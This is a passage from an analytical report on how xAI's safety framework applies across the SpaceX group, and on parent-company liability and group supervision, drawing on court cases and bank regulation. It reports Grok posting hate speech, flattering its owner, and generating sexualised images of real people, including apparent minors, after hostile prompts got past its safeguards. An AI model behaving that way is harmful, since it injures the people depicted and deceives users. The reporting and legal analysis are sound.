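Neither limit was strict. If a model answered a restricted question 5% of the time, a user would have about a 51% chance of getting an answer within 14 independent attempts (1 − 0.95^14). A model that lied under pressure 49% of the time would have passed the other test. But anyone with the results could tell whether a model had passed, and from January 2026 California's Attorney General could have sued over the release of a model that failed.

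In the June version, xAI promises to proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable after reviewing "risk tiers" and safety margins that it doesn't quantify, which would make a breach much harder to prove. But some of the new promises are firmer. xAI now commits to a full assessment of its frontier models at least once a year, and it has dropped a passage that allowed for releases whose benefits outweighed the risks a benchmark had identified. It also now aims to stop state-sponsored thieves as well as those without state backing.

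The change may reflect European rules. xAI has signed the safety chapter of the EU Code, and the June text uses the Code's four main risks and much of its vocabulary. The Code allows a company to publish a summary and give regulators a longer framework, so xAI may have kept numerical limits in an unpublished version.

### Whose models the framework covers

The June framework identifies its company more precisely than Google's, Microsoft's or Meta's frameworks do. It uses "xAI" to mean xAI LLC and applies to that company's frontier models, "such as Grok". xAI LLC is most likely the operating company beneath X.AI Holdings LLC. By 30 June SpaceX had owned the business for almost five months, but the framework does not mention SpaceX, X Corp. or Cursor.

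xAI also appears to have trained the models. Its December document includes a list of training dates, from Grok 1 in August 2023 to Grok 4.1 in May 2025, all before SpaceX bought the company. SpaceX now calls Grok "our family of frontier models", but this isn't good evidence that SpaceX Corp. trains them, because its filing defines "our" to include every consolidated subsidiary.

xAI LLC is therefore probably the frontier developer under SB 53, with SpaceX's revenue counting towards its size. SpaceX seems to agree. It told investors that its xAI subsidiary faced regulatory risk from the EU AI Act and the California and New York laws, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026).

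xAI's promises extend to Grok when it runs on X, since the model is still xAI's. It is less clear what happens when X changes the product around the model. xAI says it may run a smaller evaluation if the model's "use or integrations into xAI's systems" materially increase risk. X belongs to a sister company, so its systems may not count as xAI's, and the word "may" leaves the decision to xAI in any case.

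The framework does not cover Cursor's own models. Cursor has offered a coding model called Composer since 2025, and the acquisition did not make it a model of xAI LLC. The framework will cover any frontier models that Cursor's engineers train within xAI LLC, but not those they train at Cursor as Cursor employees, even though both teams work under the SpaceXAI name. SB 53 could still apply to Cursor directly if it trained a large enough model.

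xAI requires its risk evaluations before it releases a model "for public use". Cursor's staff are not the public, so xAI could give them an unreleased Grok without finishing those evaluations.

### Public use on X as a safety test

In both 2025 versions, xAI presented X as part of its safety work. Members of the public could question Grok openly on X, and xAI could watch the answers and respond quickly. It called this "an accelerant for xAI's model risk identification and mitigation".

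Three incidents in 2025 give some idea of how well this worked:

- **May:** Grok's account on X brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said someone had changed the account's instructions without authorisation. It promised to publish those instructions, tighten its reviews and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.
- **July:** The account posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed a code change that had been live for 16 hours. It said the fault was independent of the underlying model.
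- **November:** Grok claimed that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and as brilliant as Leonardo da Vinci. Musk said hostile prompts had manipulated it, according to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал, in *ЄС оштрафував соцмережу Х на €120 млн*.

Users on X noticed all three problems, which supports xAI's claim. xAI says the faults in May and July also came from the instructions and software around the model. Testing the model by itself before release would probably have missed them.

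But public use reveals a problem only after the public has been exposed to it. xAI also acknowledged in the same documents that people normally use AI in private, which makes outside reports less useful. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon is unlikely to ask in a public reply. Public use on X is therefore much better for discovering hate speech or flattery of the owner than for discovering the misuse that xAI's framework is mainly about.

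The November episode comes closest to a risk that xAI said it measured. xAI's 2025 frameworks include a sycophancy test, but it covers flattery of the user, so Grok could have passed it and still flattered Musk.

### The sexualised images

In late December 2025, users began replying to photographs on X and asking Grok to undress the people in them. Grok's account posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample to estimate that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI dated its December framework, in which it praised public testing on X, to the second of those 11 days.

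Grok began as xAI's general-purpose chatbot. X then built a version into its social network, which gave Grok's image tools a much larger audience, as the law firm CMS explains in *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*.

X first limited the account's image tools to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026. Restrictions on editing images of real people in revealing clothing followed five days later for all users. Ofcom (2026), the UK's communications regulator, credited these measures to X, while Muvija M (2026), in *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue*, credited them to xAI. Both companies may have been involved. It matters which of them can switch off such a feature, but outsiders could not tell.

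The restrictions did not fully work. *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) recounts that Reuters later found Grok still made sexualised images of people, even when users said the subjects had not consented.

X said it removes illegal content, suspends the accounts responsible and cooperates with the authorities. It also said anyone who used Grok to make illegal images would face consequences, according to Gamereactor's *Ofcom escalates Grok probe*. Musk said in January that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok and that Grok refused illegal requests. He said that when a hostile prompt got through, the company fixed the fault at once.

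SpaceX gave investors a fuller account of the risk, acknowledging that third parties had used its AI for improper purposes and warning that it might not control what they did. It also disclosed that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes, which have looser safeguards, created heightened legal risk, according to Particle.news' *SpaceX Tells Investors Grok's Loose Guardrails Create Legal Risk*. According to the same report, SpaceX reserved roughly $530 million for probable litigation losses, partly over complaints about the images. Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) adds that SpaceX feared losing access to some countries. These disclosures weaken the argument that users alone were responsible, because the company chose how loose to make the safeguards.

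The images mostly fell outside the framework in force at the time. xAI had adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers only certain kinds of incident that could each cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Neither of xAI's numerical limits concerned images.

However, xAI had also promised to train its public models to decline requests that show clear intent to commit a crime with a risk of severe harm to others. A request for sexual images of a child surely qualifies in most countries, but a request to put an adult stranger in a bikini is less clear because its legality varies from place to place. xAI's best argument is that it promised only to train the model to refuse, not that the training would always work.

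The June version could cover more, because xAI says it may assess risks beyond its four main categories and that severe harms can affect "fundamental rights, or society as a whole". The EU Code lists child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images as examples of such risks. But xAI has not committed to testing for them. The framework also covers frontier models, and SpaceX could argue that Imagine, its image and video generator, isn't one, because its filing defines Imagine separately from the Grok family.

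### Which company each regulator pursued

| Authority | Company pursued | Law | Steps taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | X Internet Unlimited Company | Online Safety Act | Opened an investigation on 12 January 2026; still open on 14 October |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | X Internet Unlimited Company and X.AI LLC | Data-protection law | Opened investigations on 3 February 2026 |
| European Commission | X, as the platform's provider | Digital Services Act | Ordered X to keep documents about Grok; opened a formal investigation on 26 January 2026 |
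| California Attorney General | xAI | State laws on sexual images and unfair business practices | Announced an investigation on 14 January 2026; ordered xAI to stop two days later |

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) names the Irish company that provides X in Britain. The Online Safety Act requires such a company to assess the risk of illegal content, protect users from it and remove it quickly. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Mann, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*, 2026). In the most serious cases, a court can also order internet providers to block the service.

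Ofcom also considered investigating xAI, but the Act limited its options. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) reported in February that Ofcom had limited power over images made in a standalone chatbot, and that it was examining how X had assessed and reduced the risk of deepfakes spreading on the network.

By 14 October 2026 Ofcom had finished gathering evidence and was deciding whether X had broken the law. During the investigation it found that users of some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age. X fixed this, and Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe X broke the law, it will issue a provisional view, and X can respond before the final decision.

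The Act also allows Ofcom to hold a parent company, or a sister company whose conduct contributed to the breach, jointly liable for a provider's breach. Ofcom could therefore try to make SpaceX or xAI share a penalty without showing that either provides X. Ofcom's case page names only the Irish company.

The European Commission also treated Grok's images as a platform problem. The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes* reports that the Commission asked X to preserve internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, before it opened its investigation. The investigation is separate from the €120 million fine the Commission imposed on X in December 2025, which 24 Канал attributes mainly to misleading blue checkmarks and poor transparency. The Commission also enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so it could in principle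 pursue X as a platform and xAI as a model provider over the same feature.

In California, Attorney General Rob Bonta wrote directly to the developer, xAI, telling it to stop creating and distributing the images. He relied on laws that apply to anyone who does so. He did not need SB 53, which would have been a poor fit because its duties centre on catastrophic risk.

### When platform law and model law meet

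Britain's Online Safety Act treats an AI-generated picture shared on X like any other post, according to the law firm Katten. But Ofcom says the Act generally does not cover an image that a chatbot creates without searching the internet, unless the image is pornographic or other users of the chatbot can see it. If Grok made the same picture of a woman in a bikini in its own app and on X, Ofcom would have clear authority only over the one on X.

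Platform law has an advantage over xAI's framework because it requires X to update its risk assessment before making a significant change to its service, whichever company built the model involved. Adding a tool that lets strangers edit one another's photographs is surely such a change. xAI's framework focuses mainly on models, so a new use for an existing model might lead only to an optional check.

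A platform can also see what users share, remove it and suspend their accounts more easily than a model developer can. But it can't retrain the model. If X were independent, it could refuse to add Grok until xAI fixed the image tool, and it might buy another company's model instead. Under SpaceX, X has less freedom to refuse its sister company's product. However, SpaceX can order both companies to act at once, and Musk, who controls SpaceX's board through his shares, can order SpaceX to do so.

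A government can pressure that shared owner even when its complaint is about only one company. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court froze the local assets of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, over alleged violations by X. SpaceX did not own X then, and Musk was the only link between them. The order was effective pressure, but it punished a company uninvolved in running X, and SpaceX's customers could have lost their service over posts on X. SpaceX still warns investors that this could happen again.

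Ofcom has relied on persuasion where it lacks legal powers. In January xAI agreed to stop people using the standalone Grok service to make images of real people in revealing clothing. For users in Britain, SpaceXAI later blocked pornographic images and stopped its companion chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations. The Act covers pornographic images, so Ofcom has some legal basis for insisting on that block, but it has none for most of the January restriction. If SpaceXAI lifted that restriction, Ofcom would have to persuade the company again, unless Parliament had extended the Act to chatbots by then.

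## When a parent company's own policies make it liable for a subsidiary

People harmed by a subsidiary's product can sue the parent company themselves, without waiting for a regulator. In England, the rules that a parent writes for its whole group can help their case, so a safety framework could lead to damages even if it gives nobody contractual rights.

### Two ways to sue a parent

Piercing the corporate veil makes a parent company liable for its subsidiary's own wrong, and English courts almost never do it. In *Prest v Petrodel* (2013), the UK Supreme Court limited it to cases where someone uses a company to evade an existing obligation.

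Direct liability is for the parent's own negligence. The claimant accepts that the two companies are separate and argues that the parent itself owed a duty of care, breached it and caused the harm.

The asbestos producer Cape has faced both kinds of claim. Americans injured by its asbestos won awards in a Texas court. In *Adams v Cape Industries* (1990), the English Court of Appeal refused to enforce those awards against Cape by treating it and its American subsidiary as one company. A British worker later won damages from Cape by arguing that it was directly liable.

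### Chandler v Cape

David Chandler loaded bricks at a site in Uxbridge for about 18 months between 1959 and 1962. His employer, a subsidiary of Cape, also made asbestos board there in a factory with open sides, and the dust drifted to where he worked. About fifty years later he developed asbestosis, a lung disease. The subsidiary no longer existed and its insurance had excluded the disease, so he sued Cape, the parent company.

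In *Chandler v Cape plc* (2012), the Court of Appeal upheld Chandler's victory at trial. Lady Justice Arden "emphatically" rejected any suggestion that she was piercing the veil, because the only question was whether Cape had itself taken on a duty to the subsidiary's workers. Cape had run the asbestos business at Uxbridge before selling it to the subsidiary, and knew that dust was escaping. It still set product specifications and approved major spending. Its medical adviser for the whole group researched the link between asbestos dust and disease. Arden held that Cape had a duty either to advise the subsidiary on a safe system of work or to ensure that it had one.

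She described one situation in which a parent can owe such a duty:

- The parent and subsidiary are in the same business in some relevant respect.
- The parent knows more, or ought to, about health and safety in the industry.
- The parent knows, or ought to know, that the subsidiary's system of work is unsafe.
- The parent ought to foresee that the subsidiary or its workers will rely on its greater knowledge to protect them.

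Chandler did not have to show that Cape usually intervened in the subsidiary's safety policies. Arden said that a habit of intervening in production or funding could be enough. Chandler also did not have to produce a written group policy. The trial judge inferred that Cape had one on health and safety, and Arden agreed that the judge could infer this unless Cape showed otherwise.

The same court rejected a similar claim in *Thompson v The Renwick Group* (2014). David Thompson had handled raw asbestos for a subsidiary whose parent only held shares in other companies and had no special knowledge of asbestos. The parent did not take on a duty by appointing a director who looked after the subsidiary's health and safety.

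### Vedanta v Lungowe

The next major case concerned the Nchanga Copper Mine in Zambia. The mine's owner was a Zambian company, Konkola Copper Mines, whose ultimate parent was the British company Vedanta Resources. About 1,826 villagers alleged that toxic waste from the mine had been polluting their drinking and farming water since 2005, according to the UK Supreme Court's press summary of *Vedanta Resources PLC and another (Appellants) v Lungowe and others (Respondents)* (2019).

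Lord Briggs, with whom the other judges agreed, said that owning a subsidiary gives a parent the opportunity to control it but no duty to do so. The parent's liability depends on how far it used that opportunity to take over, supervise or advise on the activity that caused the harm.

In the UK Supreme Court's judgment, Lord Briggs rejected the companies' argument that a parent could never owe a duty merely because it wrote group-wide policies and expected its subsidiaries to comply. He reasoned that a group policy might contain a systemic error that causes harm when a subsidiary follows it. He pointed out that Cape's responsibility would hardly have been smaller if it had made open-sided factories its worldwide policy.

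Even a sound policy may create a duty if the parent takes active steps, such as training, supervision and enforcement, to have its subsidiaries implement it. A parent may also take on responsibility by claiming in published materials that it supervises its subsidiaries, even if it does not. Its failure to supervise them could then be "the abdication of a responsibility which it has publicly undertaken".

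In a published report, Vedanta had said that its board oversaw all its subsidiaries and had discussed problems with discharges from the mine. The villagers also relied on a management agreement between the two companies and a statement by a manager at the mine. *Supreme Court affirms in Vedanta a general principles path to hear Zambian*, a case note by the human-rights network ESCR-Net, says the court considered Vedanta's published materials alone enough to make the claim arguable.

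That was all the villagers needed to show at this stage. The court was deciding whether the case could go ahead in England. Vedanta had not yet had to hand over internal documents, and neither side could yet cross-examine witnesses. In January 2021 the companies settled without admitting liability, so no court decided whether Vedanta had owed a duty.

### Okpabi v Shell

One month after that settlement, the UK Supreme Court allowed another claim to proceed in *Okpabi and others (Appellants) v Royal Dutch Shell Plc and another (Respondents)* (2021). About 42,500 people in the Niger Delta said that oil from leaking pipelines had damaged their health and land. A Nigerian subsidiary of Royal Dutch Shell operated the pipelines for a joint venture. The claimants argued that the parent exercised significant control over the subsidiary's operations or had assumed responsibility for them.

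Two lower courts had found no arguable case against the parent. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed them, relying heavily on *Vedanta* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2021). 39 Essex Chambers' *Liability of parent companies* explains that the lower courts had conducted a "mini-trial" on a large amount of evidence instead of asking whether the claim had a real prospect of success.

The claimants drew four routes to a duty of care from Lord Briggs's judgment. ESCR-Net's *Okpabi and others (Appellants) v. Royal Dutch Shell Plc and another (Respondents)* reports what the court decided about each.

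| Route | What the parent does | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Takes over the relevant activity, or manages it jointly with the subsidiary | Arguable |
| Defective policy | Gives bad advice, or issues a flawed group-wide policy that the subsidiary follows as a matter of course | No ruling |
| Implementation | Issues a group-wide policy and takes active steps to have the subsidiary carry it out | Arguable |
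| Holding out | Claims to supervise and control the subsidiary to a particular degree | No ruling |

According to Quadrant Chambers' *The Supreme Court revisits corporate responsibility for environmental damage*, Lord Hamblen, who wrote the judgment, considered these routes convenient headings, not a special test for parent companies. Whether a parent owes a duty depends on the same principles that apply to anyone else. Simmons & Simmons' *Supreme Court decision reaffirms Vedanta approach* (2021) quotes him as calling control "just a starting point". All parents control their subsidiaries in some sense, so a claimant has to show what the parent did with that control.

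Two internal rulebooks, which Shell called control frameworks, were important evidence because they showed that Shell organised its group by business and function as well as by legal entity. Many technology groups are organised in a similar way, and their internal approval rules could be used as evidence in the same way.

### The Shell litigation since 2021

The claims against Shell are heading for trial. In *Alame and others -v- Shell and others* (2025), Mrs Justice May of the High Court decided a series of preliminary questions. She rejected Shell's argument that Nigerian law prevented claims against the parent over pipeline spills, according to Leigh Day, the law firm representing the communities.

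In 2026 Mrs Justice Lambert let residents of Bille, one of two communities in the case, argue that Shell and its former subsidiary were responsible for every spill in the area between 2011 and 2013. The residents have identified 106 spills and want the court to infer that other spills, resulting from the same systemic failures, caused the remaining damage. Solicitors Journal's *Alame v Shell* lists poor leak detection and record-keeping among those alleged failures. The trial on liability begins in May 2027.

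The communities also allege that Shell's witnesses knowingly misled the courts between 2016 and 2021 when they described the Nigerian subsidiary as fully autonomous. The High Court will hear that allegation, according to Leigh Day's *High Court gives permission for trial of claims Shell’s witnesses knowingly sought* (2026), but the judge has not decided whether it is true. Shell has since sold the subsidiary, but both companies remain defendants because a parent that was itself negligent remains liable after selling the business.

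### Parent liability in the United States

Most large AI groups have American parents, so American law may matter more. The leading case on direct liability is *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). CPC International (later renamed Bestfoods) had a subsidiary that had owned a chemical plant in Michigan, which badly polluted the ground around it. The US government sued the parent for the cleanup costs under the federal Superfund law, which makes operators of a polluting facility liable.

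The US Supreme Court held that CPC could be liable as an operator without piercing the corporate veil, but only if it had itself managed or directed the plant's operations related to pollution. Monitoring a subsidiary's performance, supervising its budget and writing general policies are normal for a parent company and do not create this kind of liability. The court sent the case back to examine the work of a CPC employee who had no position at the subsidiary but had been heavily involved in its environmental matters.

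Many executives hold positions at both a parent and a subsidiary. American courts presume that such a person is acting for the subsidiary when managing its business. Sundar Pichai runs both Alphabet and Google, so his decision to launch a Gemini product would not by itself make Alphabet responsible.

*Bestfoods* interpreted one federal statute, whereas negligence is mostly a matter of state law. Many states follow section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute. It applies to someone who undertakes to provide a service to another and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect third parties. If they carry it out carelessly and a third party suffers physical harm, they can be liable under any one of three conditions:

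- Their carelessness increased the risk of harm.
- They had undertaken to perform a duty that the other person owed to the third party.
- The harm happened because the other person or the third party relied on them.

The service can be free. If ParentCo's staff agree to test ProductCo's models and ProductCo therefore skips its own tests, the reliance condition fits well. Merely publishing a framework is much less likely to count as a service. In *Muniz v. National Can Corp.* (1984), a federal appeals court rejected a claim by a subsidiary's employee against the parent company. General safety guidelines and communication about safety were not enough, because the parent had not taken over responsibility for safety at the plant.

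American courts are therefore less willing than English courts to base a duty on policies alone. But the two reach similar results when a parent's staff take part in the specific activity that causes harm.

### A claim against ParentCo

No court appears to have applied this line of cases to an AI safety framework. The claims against Google over Character.AI were based on what Google had supplied and what it knew, not on a group policy.

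Suppose ParentCo publishes a framework stating that every company in its group tests each model for biological risk before release, and that ParentCo's safety office checks the results. ProductCo fine-tunes LabCo's model on computer code and ships it without the test, and the safety office doesn't notice. A customer then uses the model to make a toxin and poisons people in an English town. The victims could sue ParentCo in England, where courts normally apply English law to injuries suffered there, even if the defendant is American.

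The victims would first have to show that ParentCo did more than own shares in ProductCo. If ParentCo's safety office trains ProductCo's staff, reviews their results and can block launches, the implementation route fits well. If the office does nothing, the victims could argue that ParentCo held itself out as supervising ProductCo. The defective-policy route would not fit because ProductCo ignored the policy, but it would if the framework had wrongly exempted small fine-tunes from testing and ProductCo had relied on that exemption.

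Foreseeability is probably the easiest point for the victims to prove. ParentCo requires biological tests because it expects someone might misuse a model in this way. It could reply that training the model on code gave it no reason to expect that the model would offer new help with toxins. But LabCo's original model might already have been dangerous, and researchers have found that training on insecure code can change a model's answers on unrelated subjects.

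The victims must also show proximity, meaning a close enough relationship with ParentCo. Chandler worked at a site Cape knew well, and the Zambian villagers lived near a particular mine, but the victims of a poisoning could be anyone. In *Hill v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (1988), the House of Lords held that the police owed no duty to a serial killer's victim, partly because she had been at no greater risk than a vast number of other women. ParentCo would rely heavily on that reasoning.

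The customer's own crime also makes a claim harder, because English law does not usually make one person liable for another's deliberate wrongdoing. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), vandals started a fire in an empty cinema that spread to neighbouring buildings, and the owner was not liable because it had no reason to expect the fire. An important exception applies when the defendant had control over the wrongdoer. Lord Briggs traced a parent company's duty back to *Dorset Yacht v Home Office* (1970), in which young offenders escaped from careless officers on an island and damaged yachts moored nearby. ParentCo has far less control over a customer than those officers had over the boys in their custody. The victims might do better to argue that ParentCo helped release something dangerous that it had promised to check.

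A parent's policies on protecting people from violence may not make it liable either. In *AAA v Unilever* (2018), workers on a Kenyan tea plantation sued after armed attackers targeted them during election violence in 2007. The Court of Appeal found no arguable case against Unilever, the parent, because its Kenyan subsidiary was responsible for its own crisis planning.

The case against Shell may provide a closer test. Shell and its former subsidiary blame most of the spills on criminals and illegal refining, according to ICTJ's *Nigerian Communities to Take Shell to High Court Over Oil Pollution* (2025). Pinsent Masons' *Nigerian oil spill case to proceed to UK trial as ‘nuisance’ law* reports that Mrs Justice May has already dismissed some of the claims over interference by third parties, but those claims were in nuisance, which concerns interference with land, not in negligence.

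American courts could be more receptive on this point. Under the *Restatement*, a third party's crime does not excuse a careless defendant if the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. Testing a model for misuse is meant to reduce the risk of such crimes.

Finally, the victims would have to prove that ParentCo's carelessness caused their injuries. They would need evidence that the missing test would probably have revealed the danger, that ParentCo would then have stopped or changed the product, and that this would have prevented the attack. ParentCo could answer that the customer would have got the same help from a rival's model. If ProductCo had kept poor records of its customers' conversations, the victims might ask the court to draw inferences from the gaps, as the Bille residents are doing.

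A claim like this might survive an early attempt to have it dismissed, especially before ParentCo had disclosed its internal documents. Winning at trial would be much harder, mainly because the claimant would have to prove proximity and causation. A business that lost money in a cyberattack would have an even weaker claim, because neither English negligence law nor section 324A usually covers purely financial losses.

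Users of ProductCo's own services would have a stronger claim. If ProductCo's companion app harmed a teenager, ParentCo could not argue that the victim was a random member of the public, and there might be no criminal to blame. But a framework limited to catastrophic risks would be little help as evidence, so the teenager's lawyers would look instead at ParentCo's general AI rules and how its staff enforced them.

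Claimants may also have a stronger case against LabCo than against ParentCo. Cape knew more about asbestos than its subsidiary did, whereas ParentCo trains no models and may know less about them than LabCo or ProductCo. English courts treat a parent that gives safety advice much like an outside consultant, and the same reasoning could apply to a sister company. If LabCo carelessly told ProductCo that its fine-tuned model needed no test, LabCo might owe a duty to the people who were harmed.

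A person harmed by a model from Meta Superintelligence Labs could sue Meta for its own conduct without relying on the parent-liability cases, because the lab is a division of Meta. Those cases matter more for Alphabet and SpaceX, which own Google and xAI as subsidiaries. Neither Google's nor xAI's framework mentions its parent, so a lawsuit would probably depend on what the parent's executives did or on statements the parent made elsewhere.

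### The objection that liability rewards silence

If published policies help claimants, a cautious parent may publish nothing. It could close its central safety office and tell every subsidiary to write its own rules. This would reduce its legal risk but leave ProductCo with less supervision. Freshfields' *Lungowe v Vedanta sustainability policies and the duty of care* noted that the decision, though only preliminary, had potential implications for corporate policies.

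A parent company risks more liability by actually supervising a subsidiary's safety than by making public statements about it. If ParentCo's specialists had to approve every launch, they would be taking part in the activity that could cause harm, which makes a duty of care more likely in both countries. An owner that never asked about safety would face less risk of liability.

But silence protects a parent less than this suggests, because Chandler won without a published policy. If ParentCo's chief executive regularly tells ProductCo what to ship and when, those instructions are evidence that ParentCo manages ProductCo's launches, and a court can order ParentCo to disclose the emails containing them. Shell's dispute over its witnesses also shows that it is risky to claim a subsidiary is autonomous if the documents suggest otherwise.

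Owing a duty of care also doesn't by itself make a parent liable. A parent that supervises its subsidiaries with reasonable care has not breached the duty, even if someone is later hurt. Good supervision also makes accidents less likely. For a group with $50 billion in revenue, the lost sales and harm to its reputation after a disaster could easily cost more than the legal damages.

State laws on frontier models now require some publication anyway. But those duties fall on LabCo as the developer, so ParentCo could still stay silent. The reply that publication is compulsory therefore works best for companies such as Meta, where the parent is also the developer.

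The objection is weak if the risk of being sued only leads parents to stop claiming supervision they don't provide, because the public loses nothing useful. It is stronger if parents give up actual checks. A legislature could prevent this by imposing a duty on the parent whether or not it chooses to intervene in its subsidiaries. In 2017 France took a similar approach, requiring its largest companies to publish and carry out plans to prevent serious harm to people and the environment from their subsidiaries' activities. Publishing no plan is itself a breach, and companies can be liable for harm that a proper plan would have prevented.

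## Group-wide supervision of banks as a model for AI

Regulators already oversee the parent companies of banks, even parents that choose not to get involved in the business. Under consolidated supervision, one authority supervises the whole banking group, while others may still supervise each bank in it. A well-run bank can fail because of money it lent to a badly run sister company. An AI lab has a similar problem if an affiliate is careless in releasing models that the lab tested thoroughly.

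### How BCCI avoided a group supervisor

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) had about 380 offices in nearly 70 countries when regulators closed it in July 1991. Its holding company and one of its two main banks were incorporated in Luxembourg and the other main bank in the Cayman Islands, but BCCI managed most of its business from London.

According to *The Regulators*, a chapter of a 1992 US Senate report, each authority left supervision of the BCCI group to someone else. Luxembourg did not supervise the whole group because BCCI did no banking business there. The Cayman Islands did not regulate the banks it licensed. The Bank of England considered BCCI a foreign bank, and therefore a problem for Luxembourg and the Caymans. BCCI also divided its audits between two firms, so for years no auditor saw all of its accounts.

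In the 1970s John Heimann, then New York's chief banking regulator, stopped a young man with little money of his own from buying a New York bank with BCCI's backing, after finding that nobody could determine BCCI's true finances. BCCI later secretly took over American banks through shareholders who fronted for it.

In early 1990 Price Waterhouse, which by then audited the whole BCCI group, warned the Bank of England of large losses and evidence of fraud. The Bank of England tried to keep BCCI open and tentatively agreed to let it reorganise as three separate banks in London, Abu Dhabi and Hong Kong. It changed course in June 1991, after Price Waterhouse reported that the fraud was widespread. BIS's *The Insolvency Liquidation of a Multinational Bank* (1992) reports that creditors would probably have recovered less than ten cents in the dollar without a contribution from BCCI's majority shareholders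 in Abu Dhabi.

Sir Thomas Bingham, the judge who led the British inquiry, thought the most important lesson was that governments should outlaw banking groups whose structure prevents supervisors from seeing the business clearly. A Treasury minister reported this conclusion to Parliament (Hansard, 1992).

The principle was older than the scandal. In 1979 the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, had already written that supervisors could not be fully satisfied about a bank unless they could examine its whole business worldwide, as the Open Risk Manual records. But no authority had to do this for BCCI. The Basel Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) tried to close that gap with four standards:

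- Every international banking group should have a home supervisor that can check information on its worldwide business and block corporate structures that hinder supervision.
- A bank needs consent from both its home supervisor and the host country's supervisor before it opens an office abroad.
- Home supervisors must be able to collect information from a group's foreign offices.
- A host country that is not satisfied on these points can keep the bank out, or let it in and take responsibility for supervising its local offices.

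The law-journal article *Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992) argued that the standards did not significantly improve regulation and had gaps that banks could use to avoid it.

### The supervisors' tools

In the United States, a company needs the Federal Reserve's approval to take control of a bank. The Federal Reserve then supervises the company, which has to answer the regulator's questions even if it has never taken deposits itself.

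Supervisors also measure capital across the group. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. If a parent raises $10 billion from shareholders and spends $6 billion of it on shares in its bank, the parent has $10 billion in capital and the bank has $6 billion. The group can absorb only $10 billion in losses, however, not $16 billion. Consolidated accounts remove this double counting, but they can still give a false sense of security because the capital may be in a different part of the group from the losses. When American authorities liquidate a foreign bank's US branch, for example, they pay that branch's creditors before sending anything abroad.

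American law also limits a bank's dealings with its affiliates. Under section 23A of the Federal Reserve Act, a bank's "covered transactions" may not exceed 10% of its capital stock and surplus (roughly its regulatory capital) with any one affiliate, or 20% with all affiliates together. The Federal Reserve's *Comprehensive Review of Regulation W* lists loans to an affiliate, investments in its securities and purchases of its assets among the covered transactions.

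For a bank with $5 billion in capital, the limits are $500 million for one affiliate and $1 billion for all affiliates combined. If the bank has lent $450 million to a sister mortgage company and $500 million to a sister leasing company, it can lend affiliates only $50 million more. If it lends that to the mortgage company, it can't lend anything to a third affiliate.

A bank can't avoid the limits on transactions with affiliates by lending to an outsider who passes the money to an affiliate. *12 USC 371c* counts a transaction with anyone as a transaction with an affiliate to the extent that the affiliate benefits from the proceeds. It exempts most transactions between sister banks when the same parent owns at least 80% of both. Those banks are already supervised, so moving money between them is less worrying.

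The parent also has to support its bank. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires a bank holding company to be a "source of strength", able to provide money if the bank gets into trouble. Under the Basel standards, host countries should likewise pay particular attention to how much support a parent could give a new foreign office.

Authorities that supervise parts of a banking group in different countries coordinate and share information through colleges. BCCI had one in its last years. The Treasury minister told Parliament that the full fraud came to light only after this college began to meet and a single firm took over the audit. Terence Higgins, a Conservative MP, replied that BCCI should have had a single lead regulator instead. The Senate report gives his view some support, because it describes how the Bank of England withheld information from the Federal Reserve in spring 1990, which delayed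 a full American investigation by about eight months.

### AIG had a group supervisor

The insurer American International Group (AIG) had a consolidated supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, but still needed a government rescue in 2008. This federal agency mainly regulated savings banks. It supervised AIG, a group with about $1 trillion in assets, because AIG owned one small savings bank. That bank had $1.1 billion in assets in 2010, according to testimony by the Office of Thrift Supervision (2010).

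The most dangerous business was elsewhere in the group, in a subsidiary called AIG Financial Products that had a large London office. It sold credit default swaps, which promised to cover losses on other firms' investments. Many of those investments depended on American mortgages. When the housing market collapsed, customers demanded cash that AIG did not have. The government eventually authorised $182.3 billion in aid, according to GAO's *Review of Federal Reserve System Financial Assistance to American International Group, Inc* (2011).

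Six months before the rescue, the supervisor warned AIG in a letter that the company's oversight of the subsidiary lacked "critical elements of independence, transparency, and granularity". Claims Journal's *AIG Had Early Warning from Government Regulators on Risk, Says House Chairman* (2008) reported the letter when a congressional committee revealed it. The supervisor's acting director, Scott Polakoff, later accepted some responsibility and said his staff had not fully assessed AIG's complex financial instruments, according to Consumer Watchdog's *OTS admits fault in AIG oversight*.

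The government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission mainly blamed AIG's poor risk management and the deregulation of these contracts. It also cited AIG's success in choosing a weak regulator, as Insurance Journal (2011) reported.

Others doubted that better group supervision was the answer. AIG's state-regulated insurance subsidiaries also lost heavily by lending out securities and investing the cash they received in mortgage bonds. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, concluded that even heavily regulated companies get into trouble and that governments must let them fail. Letting companies fail can discipline investors, but it is a poor safeguard against a model that helps someone start an epidemic, because the harm would come before the company's losses.

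The mismatch at AIG could recur in AI groups. If a regulator got access to ParentCo only through LabCo, it might hire people who understood model training and pay little attention to how ProductCo sold the models.

### The same tools in an AI group

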